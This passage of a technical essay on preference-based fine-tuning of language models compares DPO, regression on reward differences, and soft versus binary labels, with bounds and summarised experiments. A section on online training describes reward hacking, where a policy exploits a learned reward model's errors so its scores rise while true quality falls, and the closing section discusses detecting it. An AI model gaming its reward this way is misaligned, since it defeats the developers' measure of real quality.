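| A | 2 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.186 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 0.090 | 0.307 |

The expected true reward falls from 1.575 to 1.199. The objective falls by 0.188, half as much, because the fitted policy stays closer to the reference and incurs a smaller penalty. If the labels overrate C by more than about 1.82, the fitted policy scores below the untrained reference policy, even though the labels still rank A first.

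The damage also depends on beta. At beta = 0.1, the policy almost always produces the response with the highest implied reward, so the damage from overrating C by 1.5 is only 0.009. Overrating C by 2.5 gives it the highest implied reward and raises the damage to 1.98, compared with 0.67 at beta = 1. REBEL's repeated rounds act like a lower beta, so they also make the damage depend more on which response ranks first.

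### How large the loss can be

Let w be the difference between the largest and smallest e(y) for a prompt. The loss is at most w, and also at most w²/(8 × beta).

The second bound comes from multiplying the error e by a number t that rises from 0 to 1. The KL divergence between the policy at t = 1 and the policy at t = 0 is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of t × (variance of e/beta under the policy at t). Because e/beta lies in an interval of width w/beta, its variance is at most w²/(4 × beta²). The integral of t is 1/2, so the KL divergence is at most w²/(8 × beta²), and multiplying this by beta gives the bound on the loss. In the example, w is 1.5, the bound is 0.281, and the actual loss is 0.188. For small errors, the loss is close to the variance of e under the optimal policy, divided by 2 × beta.

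The bound is tight for small errors, as a calculation in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. Suppose the reference policy makes two responses equally likely, and the data leave open whether the first is better by Δ or worse by Δ. Whatever policy the learner chooses, its losses in the two cases add up to at least

2 × beta × log cosh(Δ/(2 × beta)).

At beta = 1, the loss is 0.01 for a Δ of 0.2, 0.87 for a Δ of 2 and 8.6 for a Δ of 10. It therefore grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones.

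With the KL penalty, the loss depends on the square of the estimation error, so learning takes less data than it would without the penalty. Estimation errors usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n data points, so the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. With good coverage, the data needed for a small loss ε grows as 1/ε, where earlier analyses had 1/ε². Cutting the loss tenfold then takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

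### Noise, offsets and bias

More data helps only with errors that average to zero. If the noise in each label has a standard deviation of 2, the average of 100 labels for the same reward difference is off by about 0.2, which lowers the objective by at most about 0.005 at beta = 1. With 10,000 labels, the drop is a hundredth of that.

However, the noise has to average out within the fit, not just across the dataset. Suppose the labels overrate the worst response by 1.5 on half the prompts and underrate it by 1.5 on the other half, and the policy learns both errors. The mean error is zero, but the loss is 0.188 on the first half and 0.040 on the second. Underrating a bad response adds less loss because the optimal policy seldom produces that response.

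An offset shared by all responses to a prompt, such as three points off every answer to a badly worded question, cancels when rewards are subtracted to form the labels, so it does not change the trained policy.

If the labels are biased toward some kind of response, training on more pairs does not remove that bias from the policy. In the table above, C ends up at 31% with either a thousand pairs or ten million. Reducing the bias requires a better source of labels or a method that follows the labels less closely, such as pessimistic distillation.

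Random flips of binary labels fall between noise and bias, because unlimited data does not remove their effect but the responses stay in the correct order. With unlimited votes and a flip rate of 20%, DPO in the three-response example fits gaps of 0.52, 0.52 and 1.04 instead of 1, 1 and 2. The policy's probabilities are 0.514, 0.305 and 0.181, and the loss is 0.061, a third of the loss from overrating C. A lower beta would correct this policy, but no beta can correct a policy trained on labels that put C above B.

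### Regression on rewards or on reward differences

When every response has its own score, a developer could also fit a model to the scores without forming pairs. *Pointwise or Pairwise* compares the two methods for training a reward model, which is then used to select the response it scores highest. The true reward is the sum of a part the model can learn and an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

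An offset between questions can give regression on rewards a slope with the wrong sign. Suppose an easy question has answers of one and two paragraphs, with scores of 8 and 9, and a hard question has answers of three and four paragraphs, with scores of 3 and 4. On both questions, an extra paragraph adds a point. But a straight line fitted to all four scores has a slope of −1.8 points per paragraph, so the model prefers the shorter, worse answer to each question. Regression on differences within each question gives the correct slope of +1.

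The paper's first guarantee covers a finite list of K candidate models. It bounds the mean squared error after subtracting each prompt's average, because only differences within a prompt affect the choice. With constants omitted, the bounds are:

- Regression on rewards: 2M + [(F² + F × S)/n + v/N] × log(K/δ)
- Regression on differences: [F²/n + (v + F × S)/N] × log(K/δ)

Here n is the number of prompts and N the total number of scored responses. F is the largest value any candidate model can give, S the largest possible score, v the variance of the noise, and 1 − δ the probability that the bound holds. M is the smallest mean squared error that any candidate achieves against the true reward, offsets included.

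Taking differences removes M, which more data would not reduce. It also divides F × S by the total number of responses instead of the number of prompts. If F is 1, S is 100, and there are 800 prompts with 64 responses each, that term falls from 0.125 to 0.002, ignoring the logarithmic factor. In one constructed case, regression on rewards picks worse responses even with many prompts, while regression on differences almost always picks the best ones.

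For linear models, which multiply each feature of a response by a weight and add up the results, neither differences nor individual scores always work better. Differences still remove the offsets, but they can make the weights harder to estimate. Suppose a model has one feature, equal to 2 for answers with a citation and 1 for answers without, and 1% of answers have a citation. Only about 2% of pairs then contain exactly one answer with a citation. The other pairs have a true difference of zero, so they contain no information about the weight, whereas each individual score does.

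The bounds account for this with a factor that compares the most extreme example to the typical one. The square of this factor multiplies a term that shrinks as 1/N². In the citation case, the factor is 2.0 for rewards and 7.1 for differences. The factor can also be larger for rewards than for differences. For example, a feature that describes the prompt and is present on 1% of prompts cancels from the differences, and the factor is 7.1 for rewards and 1.4 for differences.

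A synthetic experiment varied both effects, using 200 prompts with eight sampled responses each. On each prompt, the reference policy favoured one half of the possible responses and drew from the other half with a fixed probability. The learnable part of the reward had a typical size of 1. The table shows the true reward lost by the model trained on rewards minus that lost by the model trained on differences, so a positive number means the model trained on differences did better.

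| Share of responses from the less favoured half | No offset | Offset of 0.5 | Offset of 1 | Offset of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | −0.004 | 0.019 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.198 |
| 50% | −0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Regression on rewards won every comparison without offsets, but only slightly. Its only large win, 0.839, came when the less favoured half never appeared in the data, so no pair compared the two halves. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can mix the two losses and choose the mixture by its error on held-out differences. This mixture performed nearly as well as the better method whenever both halves appeared in the data.

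The second experiment used 1,000 real prompts, with 1,000 responses to each from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers fitted linear models to the Llama model's internal representations of the responses, using scores from each of three reward models in turn. With 64 or more scored responses per training prompt, regression on differences lost significantly less reward under all three. At 512 responses, it reduced the lost reward by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. A third test used 100 competition mathematics problems, replaced the differences with binary preferences, and used the learned scores to guide a search. Accuracy was 16% against 15% with linear models and 13% against 10% with small neural networks. These gaps are too small to mean much with one search run each.

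These experiments trained scoring models, not language model policies. The cancellation still applies to the regression on beta × h, because that regression also uses only differences within a prompt.

### When a small average error hides a large one

An accurate fit on the training pairs does not guarantee a good policy, because the policy may favour responses that are rare in those pairs. *Pointwise or Pairwise* bounds the reward lost by picking the highest-scoring response at

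2 × √(C − 1) × (root-mean-square error),

where C is the worst-case coverage coefficient from the first section. The square root appears because the error on a response with reference probability p can be √(1/p − 1) times the root-mean-square error. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound is 0.28 if C is 3 and 6.3 if C is 1,000.

Suppose the reference policy produces C once in 1,000 responses and splits the rest evenly between A and B. The rewards for A, B and C are again 2, 1 and 0, and beta is 1, but the labels overrate C by 10. Only one pair in 500 compares C with another response, and the root-mean-square error in the rewards is 0.32. Yet the fitted policy produces C 81% of the time, and its expected true reward is 0.32 instead of the 1.73 that correct labels would give. If the same root-mean-square error were spread evenly, so that no response's reward was off by more than 0.32,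 the loss on the objective would be at most about 0.05.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues measure this danger by the largest ratio between the squared error on any one response and the average squared error. Their method collects data in two stages, partly online. It needs a minimum amount of data that depends on this ratio, but beyond that minimum the ratio does not multiply the amount needed. For fixed datasets, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves the same 1/ε growth for a pessimistic learner. But in that setting, a factor that depends on how well the dataset covers the optimal policy multiplies the amount of data needed, and the paper's lower bound shows that this is unavoidable.

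*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example for DPO. Suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, and the fitted log-ratios of both are too low by 0.1 at beta = 1. Their probabilities then add up to 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to C, which the reference policy never produces. The KL penalty is infinite, so the policy's score on the objective is minus infinity, even though the fitted difference between A and B is right. Real language models give every text some probability, which makes the penalty finite. If C had a reference probability of one in a billion, it would add about 1.7 to the KL divergence.

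"The Importance of Online Data" proves that DPO needs the reference policy to cover every possible policy, whereas reinforcement learning against a bounded reward model needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. This is because reinforcement learning computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, while DPO applies it only through the training pairs. Regression on fixed pairs also needs the wider coverage, even if its labels are bounded.

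HyPO adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh responses from the policy, which need no labels. On TL;DR, a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4% with HyPO, while its KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 44.9 to 27.1. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0. Both methods used the same labels, so the gain came from constraining the policy on unlabeled responses.

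Labelling fresh responses helps more, because each round moves the training pairs toward what a good policy would produce. For regression on score differences, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* bounds the policy's error by the largest of three terms, provided each round has enough pairs. One term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of pairs per round, and another shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The third is the reward model's error on the optimal policy's responses, which more pairs or rounds cannot reduce.

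In the paper's tests on Llama 3 8B, REBEL reached a length-corrected win rate of 42.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after five rounds with fresh responses, compared with 33.9% after five passes over the first round's data. Training with cross-entropy on soft labels from the same reward model raised the win rate from 36.5% to 44.0% over three rounds. REBEL peaked at 43.8% in its third round and then declined. A version that subtracted from each new label part of the reward difference the policy had already learned did not decline, and it reached 44.1% in the fifth round.

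### Experiments that vary the noise rate

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how a policy gets worse as its labels become less accurate. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with DPO on summarisation and dialogue, and treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards. They introduced wrong labels by flipping labels at random, by sampling them from a Bradley-Terry model with added randomness, or by adding normally distributed errors to the rewards.

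Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%. The steeper decline at high noise is consistent with how random flips shrink the average label. The first 10 points of noise remove a fifth of the signal, while an increase from 40% to 50% removes all that remains. Raising beta did not help and sometimes made results worse.

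Gao, Alon and Metzler conclude that the rate of noise matters, not its type. This holds for the types of noise they tested, but none of those types favours a particular kind of response. The same noise rate can also come from errors of different sizes. Getting 20% of labels wrong required errors with a standard deviation of 1.55 on the summaries and 0.89 on the dialogues.

Later tests agree on the gentle part of the curve. With ten seeds per setting, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* reports these win rates for DPO:

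| Dataset | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |

The standard deviations are 1.0 to 1.5 points, and neither cDPO nor rDPO beat DPO by more than about a tenth of a point at any flip rate. The first column already contains some noise, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) gives the same caution about its own flip experiments. If a random 20% of the original labels are already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels brings the total to 32%, not 40%, because some of the new flips restore correct labels.

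Noise can also cancel the benefit of repeated rounds. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), iterative DPO with no added noise raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from 58.2% to 63.9%. At a noise ratio of 0.3, the win rate was only 53.2% in a later round. The paper's method, which merges models from different rounds, reached 58.9% with the same noise.

Some studies measure accuracy on held-out pairs instead of the quality of responses. In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy from 64% to 58% on Anthropic's data and from 68% to 64% on SHP. But accuracy can rise as responses get worse. When Chittepu and colleagues randomly flipped their comparisons of preference strength, win rates and the correlation between fitted and true reward gaps both fell, but accuracy rose slightly in one version of the method.

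None of these experiments varies how much the labels favor one kind of response. Fisch and colleagues' length experiment comes closest, but it skewed the sample of pairs and left the labels correct. Better evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program or model checks answers to mathematics or coding problems. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that policies can tolerate a noisy checker, and that noise may mainly slow learning if the reward remains informative. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, using wrong reference answers that a language model generated.

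*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, attributes the conflict to different kinds of noise, with random flips in the first case and wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes in the second. According to the review, corrections work when the error rate depends only on whether an answer is right, and fail when it depends on the question.

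## Comparing real-valued and binary labels in experiments

A method may beat DPO because its labels are better, or because it had better pairs, a better-tuned beta, or a judge with the same biases as its labels. Only a few published tests separate these causes.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both methods should train on the same pairs, and both kinds of label should come from the same source, so that the binary label is the sign of the real-valued one. Comparing human choices with reward model scores changes the rater as well as the label type.

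Each method also needs its own search for beta. Beta sets the target for h only when the label is finite, so a beta that suits one method may handicap the other. The searches should be equally large, because trying more settings makes the best result look better by chance. Suppose all settings are equally good and chance moves each win rate by about 1.6 points, as it does with 1,000 test prompts. On average, the best of three settings will look 1.4 points better than it is, and the best of nine 2.4 points better. Choosing the settings on separate prompts removes this bias. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a study of DPO on pairs where the larger of two models always wrote the "chosen" response, tried several learning rates and betas and picked the final combination on a separate evaluation set.

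A policy can often get more reward by moving further from the reference policy, so experiments need to account for that distance. In the three-response example, if we compared only rewards, we would rank always answering A above the optimal policy. Experiments can avoid this by comparing rewards at equal KL or by plotting reward against KL.

Finally, the judge should not be the model that supplied the labels, because its judgments would share the labels' errors. The evaluation also needs enough prompts. With 800 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs.

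### NVIDIA's ablation

Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran the most systematic test, an ablation study that changes one part of the method at a time. They used the reward model Nemotron-4-340B-RM as the "ground-truth judge" to rank the training responses, supply the real-valued labels and grade the finished policies. They graded with the judge because they considered popular benchmarks too indirect a measure of the training goal. In a trial run, the judge's scores rose steadily during training, while MT-bench scores fluctuated too much to be informative.

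To get starting models for the policies, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 responses from another NVIDIA model. For each of 120,000 further prompts from LMSYS-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, they sampled several responses from the starting model. They used the highest-scoring response as the winner and a random one as the loser. They chose settings and checkpoints using 1,024 validation prompts, then tested on another 1,024 prompts from the same collection and on 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

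The table shows how often the judge scored each policy's response above the starting model's. The 8B figures are averages over three runs with 95% intervals, and the 70B figures come from single runs. KTO treats each response as either desirable or undesirable.

| Method | Label | 8B, held-out prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, held-out prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
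| DPO | Binary | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | Binary | 71.6% ± 1.1 | 72.0% ± 1.6 | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| KTO | Binary | 65.8% ± 3.0 | 62.8% ± 1.7 | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| KL distance | Score difference | 69.1% ± 1.5 | 72.8% ± 0.8 | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Squared distance | Score difference | 63.3% ± 1.3 | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 72.1% | 73.7% |

Comparing DPO with the KL distance isolates the effect of the label best, because DPO is the KL distance with an infinite label. At 8B the two perform about equally, and which scores higher depends on the prompts. At 70B DPO leads by 3.0 points on the held-out prompts and 1.3 on AlpacaEval, but this is weak evidence because each result comes from a single run. The researchers also trained a 70B policy with the KL distance as the first round of a repeated-training experiment. It scored 75.9% on the held-out prompts, 2.8 points below the KL distance's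 figure in the table, so two runs with the same loss can differ by about as much as the two label types did.

The squared distance scored 6 to 10 points lower than the KL distance with the same labels, so its poor results are not evidence against real-valued labels. Part of the gap may come from tuning, because only the KL distance had the label scale eta to tune as well as beta. At an eta of 100, the top of the range, a score difference of 0.1 becomes a label of 10, which corresponds to a 99.995% preference. If the best eta was near that value, the winning KL-distance runs were almost the same as DPO.

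Training on four responses per prompt instead of two did not consistently improve results with either distance. Extra rounds of training helped far more. At 70B, three rounds with the KL distance, each using newly sampled responses and the latest policy as the reference, raised the win rate on the held-out prompts from 75.9% to 85.2% and then 90.3%. At 8B, three rounds of DPO raised it from 68.0% to 83.0%.

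### Why the test may favour binary labels

The same judge ranked the responses and graded the policies, so no binary label had the wrong sign. DPO treats every recorded preference as certain, which does little harm when every preference is correct, but real data are noisier. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute substantial noise in large preference datasets to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and low-effort or adversarial feedback.

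The choice of winners helped too. DPO exaggerates small gaps, but this does limited harm if the response it promotes is always the best one sampled. Suppose a developer instead sampled four responses and paired them at random. The third-best response would win one pair in six, and DPO would raise its probability as strongly as the best response's. A label equal to the score difference would keep that increase small if the two worst responses were close in quality.

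The results for fixed pairs also omit the distance from the reference policy. The researchers selected checkpoints by average reward, so overshooting the optimum of the KL-penalised objective did not hurt a policy's score as long as its reward kept rising. Training on finite labels is meant to stop the policy at that optimum. The training pairs were also not skewed toward any kind of response, and Fisch and colleagues found the clearest gains from distillation with skewed pairs.

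However, the design favours real-valued labels in one way, because the scores were exact by definition and a developer's labels never are. Even so, when the preferences were correct and the winners were good, knowing the exact size of each gap gave no measurable advantage over knowing only the order.

### Online training with a learned reward model

Sun, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies online, sampling and scoring four fresh responses per prompt during training. They compared labels from the true judge with labels from a reward model trained for one epoch on the binary preferences in the training data.

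| Labels and distance | 8B, held-out prompts | 70B, held-out prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True judge, KL distance | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| True judge, squared distance | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Learned reward model, KL distance | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Learned reward model, squared distance | 57.3% | 52.6% |

At 70B, replacing the true judge with the learned model lowered performance by 33 points and left the policy barely better than its starting model. During training, the learned model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell, which is known as reward hacking: the policy exploits errors in its reward. Label quality therefore had about ten times the effect of the choice between DPO and the KL distance.

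The learned reward model was trained on the same preferences that DPO used to reach 81.7%, but much of the information in them did not reach the policy. This doesn't show that a learned reward model's labels are always worse than the preferences it was trained on, because the online runs also let the policy search for responses that the model overrates, which fixed pairs give it less opportunity to do. The ablation has no run that trains on fixed pairs with the learned model's scores, which is the comparison most relevant to a developer who has only human preferences.

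### Geometric averaging

A soft label can also set how much a pair counts, without setting a target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, from 2024, does this with a small change to DPO. Let p be the soft label for y1, the response that the label favours, so that p is at least 0.5. The method replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities,

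policy(y1)^p × policy(y2)^(1 − p),

and the loser's with the same product after exchanging the exponents. It treats the reference policy in the same way and ignores the constants that would turn these averages into proper distributions. In the logarithm, the exponents become weights, so the log-ratio difference is multiplied by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. With z = beta × h, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−(2p − 1) × z)).

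A label of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a label of 0.5 gives a constant loss, so the pair has no effect on training. The pull on z is (2p − 1) × σ(−(2p − 1) × z). Cross-entropy on the soft label, which the paper calls cDPO, has a pull of p − σ(z). The two pulls are equal at the start of training and differ later.

| Soft label | Either method, z = 0 | Cross-entropy, z = 3 | Geometric averaging, z = 3 |
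| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.003 | 0.06 |

DPO's pull is 0.50 at z = 0 and 0.05 at z = 3, regardless of the soft label. A negative pull narrows the gap, z. Cross-entropy brings z back to the log-odds of the label, while geometric averaging keeps widening the gap. Geometric averaging therefore has no finite target and doesn't estimate a reward difference. If training continued until every pair had the same small loss, (2p − 1) × z would be equal across pairs, and a pair with a label of 0.55 would have nine times the gap of a pair with a label of 0.95. Geometric averaging depends on stopping training long before that point.

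If the votes behind a soft label p flip at rate e, 2p − 1 shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e on every pair, as average labels do, so changing beta can offset the flips. This correction doesn't work for a single flipped label with high confidence, because the method gives that label nearly full weight.

### Why soft cross-entropy lost to DPO

The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS on summaries, dialogues and everyday plans, such as the steps for seeing a film. Every method used labels from the same source, because the soft labels were probabilities from a larger model, PaLM 2-L, and the binary labels were derived from those probabilities. On the existing datasets, most soft labels were close to either 0.5 or 1. To get more labels in between, the researchers built new pairs from an existing good response and one written by PaLM 2-L. They also made two versions of the planning data with more weak preferences.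 They added no label flips in these tests.

The next table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred each policy's response to one that PaLM 2-L wrote. The three IPO columns repeat the comparison with squared loss. Soft IPO uses a multiple of 2p − 1 as its target, so it regresses on real-valued labels. Geometric IPO keeps IPO's constant target and weights each pair by (2p − 1)².

| Data | DPO | Soft cross-entropy | Geometric DPO | IPO | Soft IPO | Geometric IPO |
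| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% | 20.4% | 19.7% | 21.9% |
| Anthropic, helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Anthropic, harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 80.4% | 81.9% | 87.2% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 56.2% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| Plans, no labels above 0.8 | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 54.1% |
| Plans, mostly weak labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 58.4% | 56.1% | 61.0% |

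Geometric averaging beat the binary version in every row, by 1.5 to 2.7 points for DPO. Soft labels used as targets beat the binary version in only one of six rows with cross-entropy and two of six with squared loss. Against GPT-4's plans, soft cross-entropy won 35.7% of comparisons, DPO 66.2% and geometric DPO 72.4%.

Soft cross-entropy had the best average accuracy at predicting the preferred plan, including on pairs with plans from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where DPO's accuracy dropped from 94% to between 62% and 66%. The researchers attribute its weaker results in generation to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. Their policies always chose the most likely next word, which favours responses at the peak of the distribution, and a policy that fits the preferences accurately can still have its peak at a mediocre response. They reproduced the effect in a toy problem with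 100 possible actions, where much of the training data came from a low-reward region. With soft cross-entropy, the most likely action stayed in that region, while DPO and geometric averaging moved probability to better actions.

The optimal-policy formula explains how this happens. Suppose the reference policy gives a mediocre response 90% probability and a good one 10%, the true reward difference is 2, and beta is 1. The optimal policy then gives the mediocre response 55%, so it remains the most likely choice. Lowering beta to 0.5 cuts its probability to 14% and makes the good response the most likely, so the exact label is not the cause of the problem. DPO comes to favor the good response at either beta if training runs long enough, because its target reward difference is infinite.

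This makes the choice of beta important, and the comparison was uneven. On the plans, the researchers tried several betas for DPO and geometric DPO, which did best at 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. DPO's 0.1 was the lowest value tried, so a smaller one might have worked better. Soft cross-entropy used DPO's 0.1 without a search of its own. A lower value would have raised its targets for h and might have let it catch up. On TL;DR, however, all three methods used a beta of 0.5, and geometric averaging still did best. In geometric DPO at 0.3, a pair with a soft label above 0.67 has a larger initial gradient with respect to h than it does in DPO at 0.1, and a pair with a lower label has a smaller one, so the larger beta favours clear preferences.

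The result is also limited because PaLM 2-L both labelled the pairs and judged the responses, and each setting had one training run. In a separate check, the judge agreed with human raters on 81% of plans. On the original dataset pairs, where few labels lay between the extremes, geometric averaging still helped, but less, and soft cross-entropy performed about as well as DPO.

### Soft labels after 2024

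Later work has used soft labels in other ways without settling whether they should be targets or weights. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds protection against errors in the preference probability, but this works only with soft labels, since with binary labels the loss reduces exactly to DPO. The paper lists three ways to get a soft label from an AI judge: averaging repeated verdicts, asking for a numerical score, and reading the probabilities of the two answers. These can give different numbers for the same pair, so a comparison should use only one. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) disputes the idea that near-ties deserve little weight, arguing that they are useful with the right training.

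Wang (2025) directly tested soft and hard labels under noise in *ADPO* (anchored DPO). In synthetic tasks, a small network with 8,000 to 260,000 parameters learned to choose among four items. It was scored on the probability it gave to the best one, so chance was 0.25. Wang corrupted the data in four ways at three levels of severity and ran each case with ten seeds. The soft labels were Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the corrupted rewards.

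This study uses "standard DPO" to mean a method with no reference policy, and its anchored version with hard labels is what is usually called DPO. The relevant comparison is therefore between the two anchored versions, shown here for the most severe level of each type of noise.

| Noise | No reference, soft | No reference, hard | With reference, soft | With reference, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
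| Normal errors with 20% outliers | 0.375 | 0.418 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Shift between training and test data | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.769 | 0.755 |
| 20% of labels flipped | 0.542 | 0.559 | 0.714 | 0.702 |
| Errors with very heavy tails | 0.513 | 0.508 | 0.722 | 0.714 |

Wang reports in one place that hard labels won in 7 of the 12 cases, and in another that they won in 8. But in the published scores, which labels lead depends on whether the version uses a reference policy. Without one, hard labels lead in 10 of 12 cases, by 0.03 on average. With one, soft labels lead in 9 of 12, by 0.015 on average. Most of the individual differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, so the safest reading is that soft labels have a slight advantage in the version that resembles DPO.

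The gap between the versions with and without a reference policy is much larger but less informative, because the reference had trained for 30 steps on clean data and so gave the anchored versions uncorrupted information. With a random reference, their advantage shrank to between 8% and 15% under heavy noise. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of soft and hard labels with the same reference, but results from networks this small are weak evidence about language models.

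### A 2026 test with human judgments of strength

The HelpSteer3 experiment of Khorasani and colleagues is closer to a fair test because its judge did not supply the labels. It included a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as well as the 8B model. Each of the 36,299 human comparisons had a strength from 1 to 3, and these strengths are informative. When the other raters of a pair all weakly preferred the same response, the remaining rater agreed with them 96.4% of the time, compared with 100% when their preferences were stronger.

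Their own method subtracts a margin proportional to the recorded strength from the implicit reward difference, then divides by a scale q that a small network predicts from the prompt:

log(1 + e^(−(z − margin)/q)).

A large q makes the loss less sensitive to errors near the margin. To fit q, they trained five pilot policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured each pilot's reward differences on the remaining fifth. A final version divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length. The table gives win rates against DPO on 800 prompts, with 95% margins of error of about 3.4 points.

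| Method | Uses strength | 1B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin proportional to strength | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Offset | Yes | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin matching | Yes | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| Dynamic target margins | No | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | No | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Margin with learned scale | Yes | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Margin with learned scale and length correction | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% |

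The best method uses strength labels, but they don't explain most of its lead. With the scale q fixed at 1, the length-corrected version won 56.6% of comparisons at 8B, about the same as SimPO, which also corrects for length but ignores strength. Learning q added the other 9 points. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the length-corrected win rates were 21.6% with q learned, 17.8% with q fixed, 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. Strength labels and length correction with q fixed therefore beat SimPO on AlpacaEval, but by only 2.5 points.

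The baselines had less tuning and also did not get the extra computation that the pilots used. The choice of prompts can also change the results. Ten of the eleven 8B methods had win rates 1 to 4 points lower on these 800 prompts than on an earlier set of 400. All of them were compared with the same DPO responses, so DPO probably did worse on the smaller set.

### Warning signs during training

The clearest sign of trouble is that the label source's scores rise while another judge's scores fall. In NVIDIA's online runs, the learned reward model's scores alone would have suggested steady progress. A developer can catch this by scoring responses to a few hundred held-out prompts at every checkpoint, using both the label source and a judge that supplied no labels. If the scores diverge, the best checkpoint is probably an earlier one. Two judges trained on similar data may share a bias, so a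 small sample of human ratings also helps.

Experiments should plot reward and KL together, because if KL keeps climbing after the reward has levelled off, the policy is changing without improving. In NVIDIA's comparison of online losses, KL grew faster and reward grew more slowly with the squared distance than with the KL distance, and several squared-distance runs crashed.

If h goes far past L/beta, the loss or the code probably has a fault, or the policy is generalising too strongly from other pairs. With DPO, the developer has to choose a limit for h in advance. Falling log-probabilities for winners are harder to interpret. In the geometric-averaging experiments, DPO lowered them for both winners and losers. The researchers argue that, except in mathematics and code, open-ended writing can improve anyway because the policy moves to better responses outside the data. A sharp fall is therefore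 a reason to read samples from the policy before training continues.

With a squared loss, it also helps to track the share of the loss that comes from the 1% of pairs with the largest errors. If the errors were normally distributed, that share would be about 8%. A share of 30% or more suggests that some labels are extreme.

Response length is easy to track and can reveal a failed run quickly. In Khorasani and colleagues' tests, a method that adjusts beta during training made an 8B model's responses 2.2 times as long as DPO's and won only 8.7% of comparisons. Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor substitute for such checks, since soft cross-entropy predicted preferences best in the planning experiments but produced worse plans than DPO.
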